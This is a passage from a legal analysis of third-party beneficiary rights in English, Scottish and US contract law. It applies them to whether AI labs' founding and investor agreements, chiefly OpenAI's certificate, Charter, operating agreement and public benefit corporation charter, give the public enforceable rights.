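The contract can override these rules with an express term that lets the parties end or change it without the outsider's consent, or that requires her consent only in circumstances the parties choose. The Lord Chancellor's Department (1999) says in its explanatory notes to the Act that section 2 covers only changes to the agreement itself. For example, if a building contract lets the customer order different work, doing so does not alter the contract, so the section does not apply.

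The parties may also ask a court or arbitrator to dispense with the outsider's consent if nobody can reasonably find her or if she is mentally incapable of consenting. If they need her consent only because of foreseeable reliance, they may also ask when nobody can reasonably establish whether she relied. The court may impose conditions, including compensation.

A court cannot use this power to override an outsider who understands the proposal and refuses, and the Act does not mention outsiders who are too numerous to ask. Compensation fits the reliance reason better than the gift reason. Money can make up for a loss, but someone who already owns a gift would not normally expect to have it replaced with a payment because she could not be traced.

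Section 6 of the 1999 Act gives outsiders no rights under the contract that binds a company and its members through the company's constitution. Shareholders can ordinarily change a company's articles by a three-quarters majority, and an outsider with a veto would interfere with that power. A later amendment extended the exclusion to the incorporation documents of limited liability partnerships and the agreements that set their members' mutual rights and duties. If an English AI lab put its promise to humanity in its articles, nobody outside the company could use the Act to enforce it. The exclusion does not cover a separate investment contract, and the Act does not affect any right the outsider has on another basis.

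### Scotland before and after 2017

Scots law allowed outsiders to claim under other people's contracts long before English law did. *Scots law into the twenty-first century* (University of Glasgow School of Law, 2015) reports a discussion in which Hector MacQueen, a Scottish Law Commissioner, traced the rule from the seventeenth-century jurist Stair to Lord Dunedin, who rewrote it to add the unusual requirement of irrevocability.

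Dunedin did this in *Carmichael v. Carmichael's Executrix* (1920). A father had insured his young son's life under a policy that gave the son the benefit when he came of age. The son died soon after turning 21, and the House of Lords awarded the money to his estate rather than to the father. The son had known about the policy, which helped to show that the father could no longer take the benefit back.

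In most systems, an outsider's right may become irrevocable after it comes into existence. In Scotland, an outsider had no right unless the benefit was irrevocable. If the lab and its investors had kept the power to redirect the institute's money but never used it, the institute still could not have sued the lab for failing to pay. However, the institute did not have to accept the benefit to acquire a right, as the headings of the Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Third Party Rights* (2016) show.

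The Commission thought the old law unfit for business and for some non-commercial purposes, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *third option* (2017). The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn noted in *Changes afoot for Third Party Rights* (2017) that no other modern legal system had an equivalent requirement. The Scottish Parliament's *Contract (Third Party Rights) (Scotland) Act 2017* abolished the old rule for new contracts. Its main provisions took effect on 26 February 2018, according to the *Explanatory Note* to the regulations that brought them into force.

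An outsider can now have a right even if the parties may still cancel it and nobody has told the outsider about it. Unless the parties promise not to change the right, they are free to do so, subject to three kinds of protection.

Under one rule, if the event that entitles the outsider to payment has already happened, a later cancellation cannot take that payment away unless the contract allowed retroactive changes. Suppose the lab's profits pass the ceiling in 2030 and the contract entitles the institute to that year's surplus. If the lab and the investors cancel the promise in 2031, the institute can still claim the money for 2030, even if it first hears of the contract in 2032, but it has no claim to later surpluses. This modest rule gives an uninformed beneficiary protection that neither section 311 nor the English Act provides.

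Notice can also end the power to cancel. Once a contracting party tells the outsider about the promise, the parties can't cancel it without the outsider's agreement, even if the outsider never replies. This rule doesn't apply if the party giving notice warns that the promise may be cancelled, or if the promise depends on an event that was still uncertain when the outsider received the notice. The lab's promise would fall under the second exception because it depends on profits passing the ceiling. A letter to the institute while profits were still below the ceiling would therefore not secure its share.

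Reliance also protects the outsider in Scotland, but the test is stricter than the English one. The outsider's act must have materially affected its position, and the contracting parties must have acquiesced in the act or been reasonably able to foresee it. Cancellation must also threaten to harm the outsider materially. The parties can reserve a power to cancel despite reliance, but they can use it against the outsider only if the outsider knew or ought to have known about the reservation before relying. The English Act has no such condition, so a clause that the institute has never seen can leave it unprotected despite its reliance.

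| Rule | Does assent end the power to change? | Does reliance end it? | What else can end or limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate vesting | Not needed | Not needed | Making the contract |
| Section 311 | Yes, if a party asked for it | Yes, if material and justifiable | A lawsuit |
| England, 1999 Act | Yes, once the promisor receives it | Yes, if the promisor knew or should have foreseen it | Nothing else listed |
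| Scotland, 2017 Act | Not on the list | Yes, if material and either foreseeable or tolerated | Notice from a party; for payments already due, the event that triggered them |
| France, article 1206 | Yes, once either party receives it | Not on the list | Nothing else listed |
| UNIDROIT, article 5.2.5 | Yes | Yes, if reasonable | Nothing else listed |
| Germany, section 328 | Depends on the contract's terms and purpose | Depends on the same | Depends on the same |

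In all of these systems, the parties can specify in the contract, at least to some extent, whether and when they can later change the beneficiary's rights. Without such a term, only immediate vesting fully protects a beneficiary who has never heard of the promise, though a German court might infer the same protection from the contract's purpose.

### Does a moral promise belong to the person it helps?

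Founders often make promises that might not be contracts, so it matters whether these reasons depend on contract law. In 1955, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed an example that Cornell quotes at length. In return for a favour, a man promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. Hart asked who has a right to this care.

Hart's answer was the son. The promise is about the mother and would benefit her, but the man made it to her son and would wrong the son by breaking it. His main evidence was the son's control over the promise. The son can "waive the claim" and release the man, and the mother cannot.

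If Hart is right, a promise does not automatically give its beneficiary a moral right, as immediate vesting gives a legal one. The son and his friend can call the arrangement off, just as Judge Comstock thought Holly and Fox could. A lab's founders could likewise release each other from their promises to benefit humanity, and humanity would have no right that prevented it.

Some philosophers reject Hart's starting point. They think a right protects someone's interests, whether or not that person controls the duty. The promise exists for the mother's sake, so on their view she can have a right even though only her son can cancel the promise. But if her right lasts only as long as the promise, her son can still end both.

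The reliance reason applies more easily to morality. Suppose the mother hears about the promise and gives up her place in a care home. If her son then releases his friend without warning her, both men have treated her badly. But they may not have to carry out the original plan. Warning her in time or paying for another place might be enough. Her moral claim seems to depend more on her actual loss than her legal claim under section 311 does.

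Acceptance matters less than reliance. If the mother says "thank you" and changes nothing in her life, it is hard to see why those words should take control of the promise away from her son. It would be different if the son had told her that the promise was now hers and that only she could release his friend. He would then have given her a right, and Williston's comparison with a gift would fit. The parties' purpose could matter in the same way if the son had asked for the promise because he knew he might later lose interest in his mother's care and wanted his friend to keep his word anyway.

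### Being wronged without having a right

Cornell agrees with Hart that the right belongs to the son, but he argues that the mother has standing to complain if the friend abandons her. She can resent it, demand compensation or forgive him, even though nobody owed her performance of the promise. Cornell explains third-party beneficiaries' lawsuits in the same way. They sue because the breach wronged them, and they don't need their own right to performance.

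The argument goes against a common view in law and philosophy, that wronging people necessarily violates their rights. Molina (2026), in a review of Cornell's book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart*, calls this the thesis that wrongs entail rights. In Jonker's (2023) version, a person has a right to an action exactly when an inappropriate failure to do it would wrong that person. If this is correct and the friend would wrong the mother by abandoning her, the mother had a right all along.

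Cornell relies heavily on examples, including a Maine case, *Flanders v. Cooper*. A father alleged that a physical therapist had hypnotised his daughter and implanted false memories, which led her to accuse him of sexual abuse. The court dismissed his claim because the therapist owed duties about treatment only to the patient. Cornell accepts that the father had no right to any particular treatment for his daughter, but thinks the therapist wronged him and owed him an apology.

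Scott Hershovitz, discussing the example in the online review journal Jotwell in 2017, worries that this approach puts no limit on the number of people wronged. He imagines a therapist who tells the daughter in confidence about another patient's abuse, violating that patient's privacy. The daughter comes to suspect her own father and falsely accuses him. While driving to see his lawyer, he hits a child. If being hurt by someone's wrongful act is enough, the breach of privacy may have wronged the child too. Hershovitz thinks this is absurd, and that rights are needed to limit how far responsibility extends.

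The objection is weaker against the mother because her care was the whole point of the promise, so she wasn't affected merely through a chain of accidents. Contract law similarly limits which third parties can sue by requiring that they be intended beneficiaries. That limit works less well for a promise to humanity, because the promise covers everyone.

Cornell's account explains breach much better than cancellation. The mother's complaint depends on the friend breaking a promise, and if the son releases him first, he hasn't broken one. She may still object to the release itself, perhaps because she relied on the arrangement, but then her complaint is at least as much against her son as against the friend. If the same reasoning applies to the lab, humanity's complaint about the amendment would be against the investors as well as the lab, and it would need some basis other than breach.

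Vesting is harder still for Cornell to explain. He suggests that contract law gives nobody, not even the promisee, a legal right to performance, and only provides remedies for wrongs. But a vested beneficiary can block an amendment that both contracting parties want, which looks very much like the control over a duty that Hart took to be the sign of a right. Cornell partly allows for this when he writes that some contracts in effect promise to transfer rights to the outsider, who then holds them in the full sense.

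Sandy Steel's 2025 review of Cornell's book, also in Jotwell, lists the signs by which Cornell would recognise a right, which include the power to waive the duty, the ability to demand performance and the ability to enforce it. None is essential or sufficient alone. A beneficiary can usually enforce the duty even before vesting, and vesting adds control over whether the contracting parties may cancel it. By Cornell's criteria, vesting therefore brings the beneficiary much closer to holding a right, before anyone has been wronged.

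The beneficiary can also try to get a separate promise. Cornell imagines a woman who pays a taxi driver to collect her parents from the airport. The parents then pay him to promise them the same trip. American courts disagree about whether such a second promise is binding. In *Johnson v. SEACOR Marine Corp.* (2005), oil companies had hired a boat operator to carry a contractor's workers to offshore rigs. The operator refused to take them until the contractor signed an agreement protecting it from liability. A federal appeals court held that the operator had given something in return, even if it already owed the oil companies the same trips.

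Another federal appeals court had gone the other way in 1986. A construction company had agreed with its supplier to make payments jointly to the supplier and a pipe manufacturer. The construction company later used wording on the back of the cheques to make the manufacturer give up other claims. The court held that the manufacturer had received nothing in return, because it was already entitled to the payments as an intended beneficiary. Cornell thinks the court was wrong. The parents gain something from the taxi driver's second promise, because their daughter cannot release him from it. But they have to know about the first arrangement, or at least want the trip, before they will ask for a promise of their own.

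The mother who never hears of her son's arrangement can't do that. If the friend fails to turn up, Cornell can say that the friend wronged her, even if she finds out years later. If the son releases the friend first, she loses a benefit, but nobody has broken a promise and she has given up nothing in reliance on it. She could object only if the son had already put the promise beyond his own control, and his wish to help her isn't enough to show that he had.

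## Can the public at large be a beneficiary with enforceable rights?

Marion Seaver was Mrs. Beman's favourite niece, and Marie Biggins was the wife of the man who sold his share. The people who made those contracts knew whom they were promising to help. A promise to humanity identifies no particular person. American courts have long dealt with such promises, because cities and federal agencies constantly make contracts for the public's benefit. When a contractor fails to perform and a member of the public sues, judges usually treat that person as an incidental beneficiary and dismiss the claim.

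### The fire in Rensselaer

The leading case is *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), from the New York Court of Appeals. A waterworks company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply water for streets, sewers, public buildings and fire hydrants, and to supply homes and factories at rates no higher than a fixed schedule. While the contract was in force, a fire spread from another building to the H.R. Moch Company's warehouse and destroyed it and everything in it. Moch alleged that the water company knew about the fire and could have supplied enough pressure to stop it, but did not.

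Moch relied on *Lawrence v Fox*, but Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, rejected the claim. The city had no legal duty to protect its inhabitants against fire, so the water company had not taken over any duty that the city owed to Moch. Moch could sue only if the company had meant to be liable to individual members of the public, as well as to the city, for their losses. Cardozo pointed out that every city contract benefits the public in a broad sense, unless it is wasteful. If that were enough, a visitor who caught a cold in an unheated public building could sue the fuel supplier.

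He also thought it unlikely that the company had meant to accept so much risk for so little in return. If Moch was right, the company would have to pay for every building that burned, "though the whole city is laid low". Under New York law, even someone who carelessly set a building alight had to compensate only its owner, not the owners of other buildings to which the fire spread. A company that failed to put out somebody else's fire could therefore have owed more than the person who caused it.

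Cardozo did not rule out all claims by the public. He agreed with earlier New York decisions that had let residents enforce some city contracts. In those contracts, a water company had promised to charge private customers scheduled rates, street railways had promised to carry passengers for a stated fare, and contractors on public works had agreed to take over the city's liabilities. Cardozo found that the contracts were all intended to compensate individuals if the contractor defaulted. The Rensselaer contract also included a promise about private customers' rates, so Moch would have had a much better claim if the company had overcharged it for water.

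The fear of unlimited liability applies less to the lab than to the water company. If the lab's profits exceed the ceiling by $10 billion, it owes $10 billion, however many people might benefit. The water company's liability would have depended on how much of the city burned. The lab would face a similar risk only if people could also claim damages for the consequences of its failure to pay. For example, a patient might claim that the missing money would have funded research that cured her.

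### Section 313

The Second Restatement deals with these further losses in section 313, which covers contracts with governments. The ordinary beneficiary rules apply to these contracts unless they would conflict with the policy of the law behind the contract. But if a contractor promises a government to do something for the public and fails, members of the public generally can't recover consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the failure, such as the loss of Moch's warehouse.

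There are two exceptions. The first applies when the contract makes the contractor liable to members of the public. The second applies when the government itself is liable to the person who suffered the loss, and a direct suit against the contractor fits the contract and the policy of the relevant law. Moch would have failed on both, since the contract did not provide for such claims and the city had no duty to put out the fire.

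According to the textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights*, courts are less willing to recognise intended beneficiaries under government contracts when the government has kept control over lawsuits and settlements, when the public can easily insure itself, or when the claims are too many or too large. But a contractor's service may be so closely tailored to particular people's needs that it makes sense to treat them as intended beneficiaries.

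Section 313 would not apply directly to the lab, because neither the lab nor its investors are governments. A court might still borrow the reasoning, since a private promise to everybody could also produce a huge number of claims. But private promises arguably deserve more generous treatment. Governments are supposed to serve the public in everything they do, so a public benefit is weak evidence that a particular contract was meant to give anyone rights. Investors have no such duty, so if they specifically obtain a promise for humanity, that is better evidence of such an intent.

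### The jobs in East Los Angeles

The California Supreme Court's *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974) concerned a much smaller group. In January 1969, three companies signed contracts with the US Department of Labor under a federal anti-poverty programme. They agreed to open factories in a disused Los Angeles jail and to train and employ local residents whom the government had certified as disadvantaged. Each job was to last at least a year. Socoma promised 650 jobs in return for $950,000, and the other two companies promised 550 and 400.

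The government paid the companies a total of about $1.25 million. The residents alleged that Socoma provided only 186 jobs and wrongfully ended 139 of them, that a second company provided 90 and wrongfully ended them all, and that the third provided none. They sued on behalf of a class of at most 2,017 people. For each promised job, they claimed $5,550, made up of a year's wages and $1,000 for lost training.

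They lost by four votes to three. Chief Justice Wright accepted that the government had intended to benefit them, but he regarded the jobs as a means of improving the neighbourhood, not as gifts to the people who would hold them. The government could have given those people a right to sue, but a court could not infer one merely because the government wanted them to benefit.

Wright also thought the contracts were evidence against such a right. A government official was to decide disputes of fact, with an appeal to the Secretary of Labor, and private lawsuits could undermine that procedure. The contracts also fixed what a company had to refund for each job it failed to provide. For Socoma, this was the total price divided by 650, or about $1,460. The residents wanted nearly four times as much, and Wright thought awarding it would remove the limit on liability that the companies had bargained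 for.

He contrasted the case with *Shell v. Schmidt*, in which a California court let twelve war veterans sue the builder of their badly built houses. The builder had promised the government to meet certain specifications in return for priority in obtaining building materials. The legislation behind that contract allowed the government to obtain compensation for the buyers, which showed that the builder was supposed to answer to them for defects.

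Justice Burke's dissent in *Martinez* is more persuasive about what the contracts were for. They specified the starting wage, required training and promotion, and gave the workers a chance to buy shares in the companies. It is hard to read these terms as concern only for the neighbourhood. Burke saw no reason why the government could not want to help both the area and the people it hired the companies to employ. In his view, those people were owed the jobs as members of "a particularly defined and limited class", not simply as members of the public.

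### When somebody else is supposed to enforce the promise

The claimants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011) had an even clearer promise. Federal law limits what drug manufacturers may charge public hospitals, community health centres and certain other facilities, many of which treat the poor. Manufacturers must sign a standard agreement with the federal health department if they want Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover their drugs. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, sued nine manufacturers for overcharging.

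The agreements named the facilities as the recipients of the discounts and were meant to lower the prices they paid. The Court still ruled unanimously against the county, with one justice not taking part. The county had conceded that the statute gave the facilities no right to sue. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the agreements only repeated what the statute required and had no negotiable terms. If the facilities could sue on the agreements, they could get around Congress's decision not to let them sue under the statute.

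Ginsburg also worried that thousands of separate lawsuits would disrupt the scheme. Manufacturers used the same average prices to calculate both the facilities' discounts and the Medicaid rebates they owed the states. A lower average usually helped the facilities but reduced the states' rebates. The health department could balance these interests, but a court deciding one hospital's claim would see only some of them.

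The department had not been enforcing the scheme well. Its inspector general estimated that the facilities had overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. But Congress responded in 2010 by strengthening the department's powers rather than authorizing the facilities to sue.

This reasoning would be less relevant to the lab's promise if no statute required it. The reasoning could be more relevant if the lab were a charity, because a state attorney general would already be responsible for enforcing its charitable purpose, and a judge might not want private plaintiffs to interfere. In *Astra*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a government agency could expressly authorise beneficiaries to sue on a contract, so it is still possible to argue that clear wording would make a difference.

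### California's three-part test

The California Supreme Court's *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019) involved an ordinary private contract. Sharmalee Goonewardene worked for Altour, a travel company that had hired ADP to handle its payroll. She alleged that she had not received all her overtime pay and that Altour dismissed her in 2012 for trying to obtain it. She sued Altour, and also ADP as a beneficiary of its contract with Altour. An appeal court allowed the contract claim against ADP to proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

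Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye reviewed the court's earlier cases and set out three things that an outsider must show:

1. The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
2. Providing that benefit was "a motivating purpose" of the contracting parties.
3. Letting the outsider sue is consistent with the contract's objectives and with what the parties could reasonably expect.

The court chose the words "motivating purpose" because "intent" was ambiguous. It isn't enough for the parties to know that an outsider will probably benefit. The California Court of Appeal later applied this test when Ralphs, a supermarket chain, tried to enforce an arbitration clause in a customer's contract with the delivery company Instacart. Ralphs lost because the customer and Instacart had not made their contract to help Ralphs.

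Under the third requirement, the court asks how a right to sue would affect what the parties were trying to achieve, not whether they actually thought about lawsuits. People negotiating a contract usually think more about what each side will do than about what will happen if someone fails to do it. This test is therefore easier for a beneficiary to meet than a rule requiring that the parties consciously meant to give an outsider legal rights.

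Goonewardene failed on the second and third requirements. Employers normally hire a payroll company to save money and avoid penalties, not to improve their workers' pay. If the overtime rules are unclear, the employer will expect the payroll company to consider the employer's interests. Workers could also recover all their unpaid wages from Altour, and Altour could sue ADP if ADP's mistakes had caused the underpayment. If ADP also had to defend every wage dispute, it would probably charge employers more.

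The court contrasted this with its 1961 decision in *Lucas v. Hamm*. A lawyer had allegedly drafted a will badly, so the people named in it did not receive their inheritance. The client had hired the lawyer mainly to benefit those people, and the client had died before anyone discovered the mistake. The court let them sue because nobody else could hold the lawyer accountable.

*Goonewardene* also explains *Martinez* better than the 1974 majority did, which had relied on an awkward distinction between gifts and public purposes. Cantil-Sakauye treated the residents' claim as one that failed the third requirement. The government wanted to help the residents, but their lawsuit would have conflicted with the contracts' dispute procedure and limit on damages. On this reading, a contract can be intended to benefit people without giving them a right to enforce it.

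### Wal-Mart's code for its suppliers

Companies sometimes put promises with a public purpose into private contracts. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009) concerned a code of conduct in Wal-Mart's contracts with foreign suppliers. The code required suppliers to follow local laws and industry standards on matters like pay, hours, child labour and forced labour. It also said that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspecting factories, to implement and monitor these standards.

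Workers at suppliers' factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew suppliers often broke the code and that its low prices and short deadlines forced them to do so. They also alleged that only 8 per cent of inspections in 2004 were unannounced and that inspectors were pressured to write favourable reports. Because Wal-Mart had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, the court had to assume that all this was true, but it still ruled against the workers.

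Their main argument was that Wal-Mart had promised the suppliers to monitor the factories and that this promise was for the workers' benefit. The court found no such promise, concluding that Wal-Mart had kept a right to inspect but had not accepted a duty to do so. The sentence about inspections appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection". The same paragraph allowed Wal-Mart to cancel orders if a supplier broke the code, but gave no consequence for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

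The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises about working conditions. But the suppliers made those promises to Wal-Mart, and a beneficiary of this kind can sue only the party that made the promise. The workers had not sued the suppliers.

The workers lost because the company they sued had not promised them anything that a court could enforce. Their number played no part in the decision. A lab's contract could also give the public no enforceable promise. If it states that the lab "will pursue its mission to benefit humanity" and allows the lab to refuse investments that conflict with the mission, a court might find that the lab has protected its own freedom without accepting a duty to anyone. If instead the investors promise to respect the mission, the lab is the promisee, so a member of the public could not use that promise to sue the lab.

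### People whom the contract does not name

Humanity's claim would not fail merely because the contract names no beneficiaries. Under Section 308 of the Second Restatement, a beneficiary need not be identified when the parties make the contract. The New York street railways, for example, promised a fare for whoever boarded their trams, including people they could not have identified years earlier. Burke made a similar point in *Martinez*, writing that any member of a class may enforce a contract made for the benefit of that class.

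In a more recent case, *McDowell v. CGI*, members of such a class succeeded at an early stage. They sued a contractor of the US State Department after a breach of their personal data. The contractor had agreed with the department to take reasonable care of such data. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Unintended Plaintiffs* explains that District of Columbia law allows a claim if the contracting parties clearly intended to benefit the plaintiff or "an identifiable class to which the plaintiff belongs". The federal trial court thought the plaintiffs met this test and let their contract claim go forward.

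The same court acknowledged a presumption that members of the public are only incidental beneficiaries of government contracts. In *D.C. District Court Allows Victim of Data Breach to Sue Government Contractor* (2017), the law firm Venable therefore advised contractors not to assume that every promise to protect data gives people a right to sue. The plaintiffs had an advantage because the promise concerned their own information. A taxpayer whose data the contractor did not hold could not have made the same claim.

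Even a class that can sue over a breach may not have a vested right. In the Illinois dispute over payments for new homes, neither school district had a vested right while nobody knew which of them would receive the money.

### "All of humanity"

The successful claimants could usually say what the promisor owed them. A passenger who paid ten cents for a five-cent ride was owed five cents. An accountant could calculate the surplus under the lab's promise, but the promise does not settle who should receive the money. The lab might keep its promise by paying for malaria research, making its software free for schools or sending everyone on Earth a few dollars. If it chose malaria research, a Norwegian who got nothing would have no obvious complaint.

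If the lab kept the whole surplus, a member of the public could say it had broken its promise, but she would struggle to prove that any of the money would have reached her. She would do better to ask a court to order the lab to spend the surplus as agreed. The lab would then pay no more than it had promised. The court would still have to decide what counts as benefiting humanity, or leave most of that decision to the lab.

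The size of the class is a more serious problem. A class normally helps a court separate the people the parties had in mind from the general public. Humanity includes everyone, so a judge could easily tell that a claimant belongs to it but could not use it to make that separation. The three dissenters in *Martinez* would have let about 2,000 certified residents sue because they were not simply members of the public. Their reasoning would not help someone who sued only as a member of humanity.

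Humanity has a stronger case on purpose. A promise to give away all profits above a ceiling has little point unless the parties want other people to benefit. *Goonewardene* requires only "a motivating purpose", so investors can also want to make money. But the test applies to both parties, and if the lab insisted on the promise while the investors merely tolerated it, a court might doubt that the investors shared its purpose. This would be a particularly serious weakness in a state where only the promisee's intent counts.

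The third part of California's test could go either way. Altour had good reason to sue ADP if ADP's mistakes cost it money. The lab's investors can also sue, but they may be better off if the lab breaks its promise. This makes humanity's position more like that of the people in *Lucas*, who had nobody else to act for them. But it is hard to believe that investors would reasonably expect to give eight billion people the power to sue the lab. Claimants might make opposite demands, such as that the lab release its most capable model to everyone or never release it. A court would also be less willing to let the public sue if an attorney general could enforce the promise.

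A person who sued simply as a member of humanity would therefore probably lose, even if the lab and its investors had meant to help her. If a court did recognize her as an intended beneficiary, it would still be unclear how such a large class could rely on the promise or assent to it before the parties changed it.

The parties could avoid much of this difficulty by making a narrower promise. Suppose the lab agrees with its investors to give every public hospital in California free use of its diagnostic software for ten years, and the contract lets any of those hospitals sue to enforce the promise. The contract need not name them, and a hospital that opens in the sixth year could still qualify. Each hospital would know what the lab owed it, and the lab could estimate the cost before signing. But the right would belong to those hospitals, not to humanity. A hospital in Kenya could not enforce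 the promise, and the Californian hospitals could agree to give up the right without asking anybody else.

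## Do AI labs' founding and investor agreements give the public any rights?

The AI labs' published promises are much vaguer than a promise of free software for every public hospital in California. Most amount to a commitment to benefit humanity. Whether such a commitment gives the public a right depends on whether somebody has made a binding promise, whether the public is its intended beneficiary, whether a clause denies rights to outsiders, and who has the power to amend the agreement. Several of the most important agreements are not public, so some of the answers for those are guesswork.

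### OpenAI's certificate of incorporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation, which created it and set out its purpose, is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general. Lawyers also call a certificate of incorporation a charter, but OpenAI's Charter is a separate document from 2018.

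The certificate gave OpenAI the purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. According to the certificate, this technology "will benefit the public", and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing it for others to use and adapt. The certificate also makes OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes. None of its income or assets may benefit directors, officers or other private persons, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

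The certificate is clearly meant to benefit the public, and nothing in it denies rights to outsiders. A promise is much harder to find. "Will benefit the public" reads more like a prediction than a promise, and "when applicable" lets OpenAI decide what to publish. There is also no obvious promisee, because Jonathan Levy signed the certificate alone, as the person setting up the corporation. A donor might have given money in return for a similar promise, but then the contract would be the donor's agreement with OpenAI, not the certificate.

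California charities commonly use the words "irrevocably dedicated" to qualify for tax exemption. The words require the property to stay in charitable use, and enforcing that is mainly the job of state attorneys general. During OpenAI's later restructuring, Lawfare noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether the lab's plans fit its articles of incorporation.

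The certificate has no amendment clause, but Delaware law allows it to be amended. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws give its members a vote on any amendment and make the directors its members, although the certificate provides that the corporation has no members. In 2017 the registration form listed three directors: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark. Under the bylaws, those three could vote to change the purpose clause without anyone else's consent.

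The board later changed it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the restructuring, gives the newer purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The bylaws also show that their drafters knew how to protect a right from later amendment. One article, which allows OpenAI to cover its directors' and officers' legal costs, is "deemed to be a contract" with each of them. If OpenAI repeals it, they keep their protection for anything they did before the repeal. The public has no such protection. The closest clause lets the board withdraw a grant, subject to "any rights of third parties" under a related contract. This might help a research institute with a grant agreement, but not a member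 of the public without one.

### Mission statements and the 2018 Charter

A nonprofit's purpose clause limits what it may legally do with its money and powers, while its mission statement describes what it is trying to do and can usually be rewritten without a formal amendment. In its registration form, for example, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2015 certificate never included that phrase, so OpenAI could drop it without changing its legal purpose.

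*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from year to year. In the version for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one, which is about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, quoted by Fortune (2026), took the changes as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

That may be a fair reading of OpenAI's priorities, but the shorter statement closely matches the purpose already in the nonprofit's certificate. The edit alone did not change anyone's legal duties. In a contract case, a mission statement can still be evidence of what a donor and a lab meant when they made an agreement.

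The 2018 Charter contains more definite commitments. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a strict duty of loyalty and care, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project.

OpenAI's Charter comes closer than any other OpenAI document to naming humanity as the party to whom the company owes something. But OpenAI published the Charter on its own and asked for nothing in return, so there is no contract for a third party to enforce. For the same reason, OpenAI would not need anyone else's agreement to revise the Charter, which has no amendment clause.

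Even if the Charter were a contract, a rival lab close to AGI might have a better claim than the public, because it could at least argue that OpenAI had promised to help it. A court might answer that OpenAI wanted to prevent a dangerous race and that helping the rival was only a means to that end, like the jobs in *Martinez*.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the renewed commitment to the Charter that Delaware's attorney general had obtained from OpenAI. But it pointed out that the Charter's promise to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

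### The operating agreement

In 2019 OpenAI moved its business into a for-profit limited liability company (LLC) to raise money from investors. An LLC's operating agreement is a contract among its owners, so OpenAI's agreement had several parties who exchanged promises, unlike the certificate and the Charter. It also capped investors' profits, which makes it the closest real equivalent of the invented lab's contract.

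OpenAI did not publish the agreement. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that Delaware requires an LLC to file only a brief certificate of formation. But they quote a notice sent to every investor, which advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that they might lose all their money. The company's duty to the mission and to the principles of the Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. *Not For Private Gain* describes the agreement as giving those who ran the company a primary duty to advance the mission.

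The notice makes more sense as a warning to investors than as a promise to them for humanity's benefit, because people who buy shares do not usually ask a company to put something else ahead of their returns. On this reading, those who invested anyway accepted that they could not complain if the company sacrificed profit for the mission. If so, the company promised the public nothing and protected its own freedom, as Wal-Mart did with its right to inspect factories.

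The full agreement might contain a clearer promise. Delaware law allows an operating agreement to give rights to people who are not parties to it, and even to require their approval for amendments. OpenAI could therefore have named a body to represent the public and given it a veto over amendments, but there is no public sign that it did.

Investment contracts more often exclude rights for outsiders. The National Venture Capital Association's model investors' rights agreement, which many American start-ups adapt, gives rights only to the parties and their successors unless it expressly says otherwise. A similar clause in OpenAI's operating agreement would have made a claim by the public very difficult.

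### OpenAI Group PBC

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the LLC with OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company materially affects. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all directors and received 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft received 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees hold the rest.

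The certificate is public. As Fried and Reiter quote it, the company "will promote" the public benefit of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, the directors "must solely consider the Mission", not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. This wording is firmer than the 2015 certificate's because it specifies what particular people must do and omits "when applicable".

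It also covers less than the LLC's rule, which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. A decision about lobbying or prices may fall outside "safety and security", in which case the directors only have to balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not explained publicly how it interpreted that phrase.

The rest of the safety clause protects directors. A director who follows the rule has satisfied her fiduciary duties and cannot be liable for doing so. Suppose the board withholds a profitable model because it might help people make biological weapons. Shareholders who lost money could not successfully sue the directors for that decision. If the board instead releases the model for profit, the directors have broken the rule, but the clause gives no claim to the people the model harms.

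The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records that the company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend any part of the article on public benefit, so Microsoft and the other shareholders can't remove the mission by themselves. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change to the mission.

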